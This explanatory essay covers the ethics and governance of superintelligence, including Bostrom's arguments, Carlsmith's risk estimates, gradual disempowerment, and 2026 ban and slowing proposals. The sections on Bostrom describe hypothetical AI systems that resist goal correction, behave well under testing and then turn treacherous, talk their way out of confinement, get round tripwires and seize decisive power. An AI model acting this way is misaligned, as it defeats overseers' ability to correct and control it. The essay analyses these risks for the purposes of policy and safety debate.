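# Superintelligence as an Ethical Issue: The Case For and Against Governing It Now

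## What superintelligence means and what governing it now would involve

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether the prospect alone calls for action, and in 2026 the argument reached the US Congress and talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Some participants want governments to prohibit superintelligence in advance, while others want companies to build it as soon as they can. Some critics think the subject draws attention away from AI systems already in use. These groups disagree partly because they use the word differently or are answering different questions.

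### The definition and its test cases

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition concerns only performance, so the intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. An earlier version in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also leaves open whether the intellect is conscious, so a person can fear or welcome superintelligence without any theory of machine consciousness.

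To count as a superintelligence, a system must be a single intellect that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom added in 2003 that it was not vastly better than the best humans even at chess. Current chess engines easily beat every human player, but they still don't qualify because they only play chess.

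Corporations and the scientific community fail Bostrom's definition for a different reason. Both can do things that no individual can, but he excludes them because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects and because they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Slowness is a weak reason to exclude organisations, though, because they can act quickly where they have prepared. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later book, gives the example of the shop chain Target protecting its chewing gum from theft. Target reacts as fast as an individual would because it has put an employee on the spot with instructions, though the thinking behind those instructions may have taken months or years. The exclusion therefore has to rest mostly on integration, which comes in degrees.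 This could matter for AI, because a thousand copies of one model working in parallel look in some ways more like a firm than like a brain, and Bostrom's definition does not specify how closely they would have to work together to count as one intellect.

The hardest case is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2026 is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. It is far broader than Deep Blue, so narrowness does not rule it out as a superintelligence. It falls short because reliability is part of performance. An adviser who gives nine brilliant answers and then an absurd one does not outperform a good human adviser in work where one bad answer can ruin the client. Bostrom anticipated something like this uneven profile when he wrote that artificial intellects might avoid some human errors and yet make mistakes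 that "not even the most hapless human would make". Frontier models therefore do not yet qualify, though this is a judgement call because "vastly" and "practically every" have no numerical thresholds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. AGI is as broad as superintelligence but doesn't far exceed human ability, whereas a chess engine far exceeds people at only one task. In his answer to the website Edge's annual question in 2009, Bostrom wrote that human-level AI might take decades or centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker. The definition of superintelligence doesn't include this forecast, so someone can expect AGI and still doubt that superintelligence would follow soon.

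Speed makes the boundary between the two harder to draw. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks in ways people cannot. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom's definition does not depend on how an intellect gets its results, so a sufficiently fast human-level mind might qualify. Such a mind would very likely outdo any human scientist, but it is less clear that it would also be wiser.

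### How the word travelled

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human being. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, so the founding text favored haste, although he added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge, who quoted Good at length and complained that he had not followed up the disturbing consequences, said he would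 be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed. Bostrom's six-page conference paper of 2003 treated the subject as a problem in ethics, and his book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Brundage noted in a review of the book that the topic had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

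Lawmakers and diplomats took up the issue much later. By December 2025, Frazier (2025) complained in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* that American states were passing AI laws "often grounded in concerns about existential risk". Most of the political activity came within a few days in September 2026. On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the next day, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version on September 24. On September 25, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Both bills went to committee. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*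 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what shape AI legislation would take.

Official American usage no longer matches Bostrom's. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in the US Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises this broad definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which seems to include the software that recommends films on a streaming service. The Chinese government's account of the September agreement calls the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater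 Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The two senses now appear side by side. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for ordinary military AI, then a few paragraphs later quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on how hard it is to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang is using the term in Bostrom's sense. Sanders and Casar use it in roughly the same sense, though their statutory wording is looser. The philosophical dispute is about that older sense, so a statement from Washington about "SI" may have no bearing on it.

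### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that governments should "take superintelligence seriously" could mean that superintelligence is plausible, that a great deal would be at stake if it came, or that somebody should do something about it now. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Plausibility is a matter of computer science and forecasting: whether there is a real chance that someone builds such a system, and over what period. The stakes depend on what the system would do. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen without anyone dying. Bostrom worried about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential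 to human flourishing. The stakes also include benefits, since a system that powerful might cure diseases. Other technologies pose existential risks too, and Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, allowed that one of them might destroy humanity first.

Whether to act now is a question about measures, and a person can answer yes on plausibility and yes on stakes and still answer no here. Vinge came close to doing so. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and named human extinction as one possible result. Yet he held that laws against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is too large to forgo. (He did not counsel doing nothing. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, and admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right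 one.)

A little notation shows why his position is coherent. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives and ends in catastrophe, *L* the size of the loss, Δ the amount by which some measure taken today would lower *p*, and *c* the cost of that measure. On ordinary expected-value reasoning the measure is worth taking when

Δ × *L* > *c*.

The probability *p* affects the inequality only by limiting Δ, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, which most people would find alarming. If a national ban only moved the work abroad, Δ would be zero and no value of *L*, however large, would justify the ban. If the ban stopped careful developers but not careless ones, Δ would be negative. When *L* is enormous, even a tiny Δ is enough to satisfy the inequality, though whether anyone should trust so small an estimate is disputed.

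Vinge's worry about rivals is one way to reach "yes, yes, no". Another is to think that nobody yet knows enough about the eventual systems to write a useful rule, so Δ is small today and will be larger later. A third is to argue that *c* is large. Frazier argues that experimentation by the laboratories is the best way to learn how to reduce AI's risks, so restricting it would sacrifice safety as well as other benefits. He wants Congress to stop states from treating "the smallest possibility of existential disaster" as grounds for extreme precaution. Each of these arguments needs its own answer, and showing that superintelligence is more likely than people think would not answer any of them.

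Conversely, a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want outside auditors to check whether current models help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, because those dangers do not depend on superintelligence.

### A scale of measures

"Governing superintelligence now" can mean anything from funding research to imprisoning people. Ordering the measures roughly by how much they restrict developers makes it easier to see what someone is proposing.

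**Research and monitoring** let developers continue as before. Governments or charities pay for work on alignment, track what models can do and collect reports of accidents. The US–China dialogue has so far been of this kind. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the Americans also hoped to share good practice in testing advanced models.

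**Disclosure and audits** require developers to show outsiders what they are doing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary version. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The firm thinks such promises can gain legal force over time, because regulators may treat a broken public commitment as deceptive and courts may come to treat the promises as a standard of reasonable care.

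**Licensing** means that a developer needs permission. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

**Slowing** covers pauses, caps and deliberate delay. The same bill includes a pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

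**Prohibition** is the strictest option on the scale. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions. The bill therefore includes measures at three points on the scale, and a legislator could reasonably support its licensing scheme but vote against its ban.

The order is only approximate. A compulsory audit can constrain a company more than a voluntary pause. A measure's effect also depends on which systems it covers. A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict nobody today, because no superintelligence exists, whereas a licensing scheme for current models would bind companies at once. A ban would begin to constrain developers when it covered systems that might lead to superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill does restrict systems that could help create it.

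Five positions dominate the argument. Each has internal disagreements that a table cannot show, but their centres of gravity are roughly these:

| Position | Is superintelligence plausible? | What is at stake? | Which measures now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early concern | Yes, though the chance may be small | Possibly the whole human future | Research and monitoring at least; many holders add disclosure and audits |
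| Prohibition or slowing | Yes, and perhaps soon | Human survival and control | Slowing or prohibition, often with licensing |
| Prompt development | Yes | Vast benefits, which delay would forfeit | Research and voluntary checks; little or nothing above them |
| AI as a normal technology | Doubtful, or not a useful way to frame the matter | Large effects that spread slowly, as with earlier technologies | Research, disclosure and resilience (a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm) |
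| Priority for present harms | Doubtful, or beside the point | Injury to people whom AI already affects | None aimed at superintelligence; binding rules for systems in use |

The scale ranks people by what they would do about superintelligence, not by how much AI regulation they want. A critic in the last row may favour tougher laws on hiring software or police surveillance than anyone in the first. People who are alarmed about the stakes also do not always fall towards the restrictive end. Bostrom did more than anyone to make superintelligence a topic in ethics, yet he ended his 2003 paper by recommending that people build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

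## Bostrom's case for concern before such systems exist

Most of Bostrom's 2003 paper explained why building superintelligence would take such care. He thought nobody had good reason to assume that the chance of it arriving within the lifetime of someone then alive was negligible, though he did not claim it was close. Even a small chance, he thought, deserved serious attention because the consequences would be so great. He began with how superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions and ended by claiming that the first goals its builders gave it could determine humanity's future.

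### Why experience with other technologies might not carry over

People usually make a technology safe by using it. Early steam boilers burst, engineers found out why, and later boilers burst less often. Bostrom's list of differences gives several reasons to doubt that superintelligence could be made safe this way.

Superintelligence might be the last invention people need to make, because it would do research better than they could and so speed up progress in every other field. Bostrom foresaw cures for ageing and disease, space travel, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Society would have to adapt to many new technologies at about the same time. Copying would speed up progress further. Each new surgeon takes years to train, but once one artificial mind exists, a second costs little more than the hardware to run it.

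Superintelligence might also arrive too suddenly for legislatures to respond. Bostrom expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quick, and in 2003 he thought it might take days rather than years, partly because such a system could improve itself.

A general superintelligence would not necessarily behave like a tool, because it could make its own plans, and its motives need not resemble human ones. People who imagine a robot revolt assume that a machine would resent servitude as they would. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity, or in one that wanted only to make paperclips and resisted every attempt to change that goal.

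Some of these claims are better supported than others. Any AI model can already be copied, but the claim that superintelligence may arrive suddenly is a conjecture. Bostrom gave it one paragraph in a paper he described as a "cartoonish sketch".

### Why the first goals would matter so much

Bostrom thought that if one system had all these advantages before anyone else did, it might have no rival. It could out-plan its opponents and use technologies they lacked, so it could kill them, win them over or block them. Locking it up might not help, because even a system that could only exchange text with its keepers might persuade them to let it out. His evidence for this was thin, as it came from informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the machine.

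Writers often support the link between intelligence and power with an analogy: people decide the fate of chimpanzees because people are cleverer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, found the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never decided their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build. He still thought that creating agents much more intelligent than humans was playing with fire.

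But if the first system could bring about almost anything it aimed at, the outcome would depend on its aim. In Bostrom's example, a well-meaning team mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. The harm comes from a goal that leaves people out and enough power to pursue it without limit, not from malice. The same goal would be harmless in an ordinary factory robot. A respectable goal can have the same result. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a thought experiment, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the proof.

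A common reply is that anything so intelligent would realise that nobody wanted this. Bostrom agreed that it would. He expected a superintelligence to surpass people at ethics, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He suggested that its builders could ask it to work out what they really meant by a request, or how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. But this helps only if the system's goal is already to do what they meant. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win.

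### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom argued that a system's goals would be stable. Suppose its top goal is X and it could rewrite itself to want Y instead. It has to judge that option by its current goal, X, so the rewrite is a bad choice if wanting Y would make X less likely to happen. Bostrom compared this to a true friend, who also wants to go on being your friend.

He offered this as reassurance, since a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. But the paperclip maker has the same reason to keep its goal and to prevent its programmers from correcting it. If the argument is right, mistakes would be as permanent as successes, which makes the first attempt very important.

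The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom stated. It rules out only deliberate change, so a bug or a copying error could still alter a system's goals. It also depends on the change making the system's current goal less likely to be achieved. A machine that wants paperclips might have reason to stop caring about them if someone credibly offered to run a million paperclip factories forever in return.

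The argument's biggest limit is that it assumes the system has a definite top goal. Bostrom noted that people mostly don't have one, so the argument need not apply to them. He took this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal structure, but current developers can't simply follow that advice. Carlsmith describes machine learning as a search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, in which developers don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. A system with several vague and competing aims might drift away from friendliness, but it might also accept correction more readily than the paperclip maker would.

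### What the 2014 book added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* kept this structure and filled in two parts that the paper had only sketched. The paper had said that the first system might be "unrivalled", and the book introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether anyone would gain such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be competing if that step took decades, but if it took a week, the rival would face a finished superintelligence before its own project had begun that step. The advantage could belong to the system itself or to the company or government that controlled it.

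The book also named the "control problem", the question of how builders can make sure that something more intelligent than they are does what they want. Bostrom sorted the possible answers into two kinds. Builders can limit what the system can do, for example by isolating it or installing tripwires that shut it down, or they can shape its goals. He thought limits could work only temporarily, because a superintelligence would probably find a way round them eventually.

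The book's idea of a "treacherous turn" best explains why the work would have to come early. A system with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak enough for its builders to switch off, and to stop once they no longer could. Good conduct during testing would then be poor evidence of good goals, and learning from failures, as people did with steam boilers, would fail where people needed it most.

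### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the paper and the book give roughly this argument:

1. People can build superintelligence, and sooner or later someone probably will.
2. The first such system, or whoever controlled it, could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. What happened next would depend on the system's goals, and good goals do not come automatically with intelligence.
4. Nobody could reliably correct bad goals once the system was running.
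5. Work done beforehand can improve the chances of good goals or lasting control.
6. So people should do that work before superintelligence exists.

Critics have attacked each of the first five premises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts premise 1, at least for the current approach to building AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, cites him as an example of someone who thinks that enlarging language models will not produce even AGI. The paper also cites the philosopher David Thorstad when discussing the doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that each new system could have more of.

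The philosopher Leonard Dung questions premise 2 because he expects there might be many superhuman systems, in which case those with good goals could restrain the others. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticise the two theses behind premise 3, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Rory Svarc accepts that an AI system's goals might conflict with human ones but denies that conflict has to end in destruction, since nation-states have conflicting goals all the time and do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence helps keep the peace between states, but works only between powers of roughly comparable strength. Their reply is good if premise 2 is true, but weaker if Dung is right.

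Carlsmith, who is worried himself, rejects premise 4 as a general rule. He thinks smaller failures could come first and lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, as nuclear accidents did for nuclear power. In defending experimentation, Frazier in effect denies premise 5. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Timnit Gebru has questioned how far such worries deserve serious attention at all. Her criticism doesn't fit any one step of the argument.

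Premises 1 to 5 support doing some work in advance, such as funding a few dozen researchers, but they don't by themselves support a ban.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate probabilities for an argument of this type. His version assumes less than Bostrom's. The systems need not be superintelligent, and no single one has to dominate the world. They need three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

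| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
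| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1 percent, so Carlsmith's rounded figure of about 5 percent is correct. The two estimates of 40 percent are much of the reason it is so low. One concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith expected full safety to be very hard, but thought that testing, liability and fear of a backlash would keep many dangerous systems out of use. The other concerns the growth of the damage. He noted that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is terrible but far short of humans losing control.

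These numbers date from April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10 percent. The note doesn't break the new total down by premise, but raising both 40 percent estimates to 57 percent would produce a total that high.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can make a risk look smaller than it is. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so a story divided into more steps gets a lower overall probability. Six steps at 80 percent give 26 percent, and twelve give 7 percent, even if the twelve describe the same events in finer detail. People also struggle to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Someone estimating the fifth premise should picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, but may instead picture governments coping about as well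 as they do today. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith therefore called his figure a lower bound, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

Estimating the conclusion directly has the opposite fault, because it makes it easy to overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also had more general reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions usually turn out to be wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about it. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6 percent. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent between the versions.

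His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. The 5 percent figure is too unstable to rely on, but the table is more useful for identifying where two people disagree. For example, a reader who accepts all his estimates except the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems, and lowers that to 10 percent, gets a total of 1.3 percent.

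### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

The sudden arrival of superintelligence is the easiest part of Bostrom's argument to doubt, and several later versions don't rely on it. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which one abrupt event ends or permanently cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

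Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. The scenario involves no superintelligence and no system trying to take over. People who work on AI's present harms already study every element of it, so Kasirzadeh thinks the two camps may be worried about different stages of one process.

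It is hard to show that such a collapse would be unrecoverable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions gradual scenarios on different grounds, because they assume that technological progress continues without interruption. For example, the blackouts in the 2040 story would presumably also stop the data centres.

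In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow loss of control in which the economy keeps running and may even thrive. They start from the premise that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent pays for labour. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and the customer has earned wages too. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply, that mutual dependence would end. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to respond to what its citizens wanted.

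Competition is expected to drive the process. Firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't, and young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. Resisting would be difficult because each kind of power strengthens the others. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money on influencing the laws meant to protect workers. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

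This argument assumes AI that can replace people in almost every role, which is roughly AGI or better, but it doesn't assume a jump in capability or a hostile machine. It also assumes that voters would fail to use their political power while they still had it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why that might happen, but not why it would be inevitable. If they are right, solving Bostrom's control problem would not be enough, because every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

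A small group could also deliberately use a superintelligence to take control. Bostrom warned in 2003 that its creators might build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. Even if the system worked exactly as designed, the result could be a permanent dictatorship. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate excludes such cases because it covers only systems that seek power against their designers' intentions, so it is not an estimate of the whole risk from AI. Work on alignment alone might even increase this danger by making machines more obedient to a would-be ruler.

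### The demand for survival stories

All these arguments describe how things go wrong, and a sceptic can call any of them speculative. Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden of proof to the sceptic. They reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. ("Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.) Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises is false, and Cappelen and colleagues ask how it could be. They find four main explanations, each with its own difficulty.

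- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard. But progress so far has been fast, and vast amounts of talent and money are going into more.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into more powerful systems. But every country has a reason to carry on while others stop.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources, and may resist human plans to control them.
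- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But the safety methods would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable they can be.

These work like layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the probabilities that each layer holds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

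Cappelen and colleagues multiply probabilities as Carlsmith does, but their method has the opposite bias, because omitting any survival story makes the risk look too high. Dung raised this objection and suggested adding a scenario in which many AI systems restrain one another. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk in principle, but they doubt that it overstates the risk by much.

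They also argue that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories. The formula only partly supports this. If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6 percent. At 68 percent each, which does not seem wildly optimistic, it falls to 1 percent. But the layers may fail together. A world too divided to agree on a ban may also be too divided to enforce oversight, so *s*₄ could be far lower after the earlier failures than it looks today.

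Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. It is not obvious why anyone should start there. Someone who doubts the second premise can fairly ask for evidence for it before explaining how humanity would survive. But it is reasonable to ask for that explanation from anyone who claims to be confident of survival, since that confidence must rest on something.

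The timescale matters more for policy. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with survival over a few thousand years. A technical plateau is much harder to believe in over that period, because a barrier that lasts fifty years is not enough. But a high risk over thousands of years may be weak evidence about the risk in the next decade. Their four stories still suggest different policies now. Someone who relies on a technical plateau need do very little, while someone who relies on oversight should invest in monitoring and accident prevention. Someone who relies on a ban should prepare to use the first serious AI accident to win support for it, and would still have to persuade the whole world to join.

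## The case for prohibiting or slowing development now

Prohibitionists do not want to wait for such an accident. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), head of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Others, including the head of one leading AI company, ask only that development slow down. The two groups share many worries but disagree about what extra time would achieve.

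### Why the ban would have to come first

The argument for prohibition is roughly that nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people, and nobody could undo the loss of control, so a ban is useful only if it takes effect before such a system is built.

Miotti explained the technical worry in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Engineers use enormous amounts of computing power to grow an AI model from data rather than writing it line by line, so they can test what it does without understanding how it works. He cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. That figure can only be an impression, because there is no agreed way to measure such understanding. Miotti added that even if one team succeeded, a less careful company or country could still build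 a dangerous system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on Earth but can't reach to repair after launch. Similarly, developers can practise control only on systems too weak to escape it, and the method then has to work the first time on a system strong enough to escape.

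The claim that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence is modest, and nobody has demonstrated a method that would refute it. It is enough to support a ban that ends when someone finds a method. A permanent ban needs either something closer to a forecast that nobody will find one in time, which is much harder to support, or a separate reason for not wanting superintelligence at all.

People can support prohibition without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Someone who accepts a figure like that could reasonably want a ban if it would reduce the risk enough.

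Most laws come after the thing they regulate, as seat belt requirements came years after cars, but prohibitionists think this can't work for superintelligence because a finished system might be able to resist enforcement. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill, told Parliament it would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Enforcement might also become harder even if nobody builds superintelligence soon. Miotti expects better algorithms and chips to shrink the resources a project needs, perhaps within a few years, until governments can no longer detect one and terrorists can afford one.

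Nobody can know in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a ban early enough to prevent one also has to stop some work that would never have led to one. How much harmless work it stops depends on how lawmakers word it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to do it safely and keep control of it, and until the work has "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who agree on little else, such as Susan Rice, a former US national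 security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would stay if scientists agreed that a project was safe but the public didn't want it. The Statement therefore treats superintelligence as a public choice as well as an engineering problem. It also puts the burden of proof on developers. Companies can sell most products until someone shows that they are dangerous, but the Statement would treat superintelligence like a new medicine, which companies can't sell until they have shown that it is safe.

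Unlike a drug company, which can run trials, a developer under this ban couldn't build the system it had to prove safe. Scientists could study weaker systems instead, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the space probe, the results might not carry over, and the scientific condition could stay unmet for a very long time. The Statement also doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would measure public support. A petition can leave this vague, but a law with the same conditions would need someone to decide when they were met.

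### Slowing down instead

An open letter in March 2023 had made a much smaller demand. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories continued training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

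Slowing has since gained support inside the industry. Employees of AI companies asked for it in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the news agency ANI summarised as three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. These steps demand less than the Statement does because they let development continue while outsiders learn more about it.

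Senator Sanders thinks it is too weak. In a remark that Common Dreams quotes, he compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing up on the gas pedal is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Whether he is right depends on what happens during the extra time. Suppose that superintelligence is *T* years away at the present pace, that researchers need *S* years to find a reliable way to control it, and that slowing makes development take *k* times as long. Slowing then saves the situation only if

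*T* < *S* ≤ *kT*.

If superintelligence would take 6 years to develop at full speed, it would take 12 at half speed. That is enough time if the problem of controlling it takes 10 years to solve, but not if it takes 20. A ban that lasted until someone solved the problem would work in both cases, provided that everyone obeyed it. Prohibitionists tend to think a solution will take a very long time, so they expect that slowing development would only postpone the disaster.

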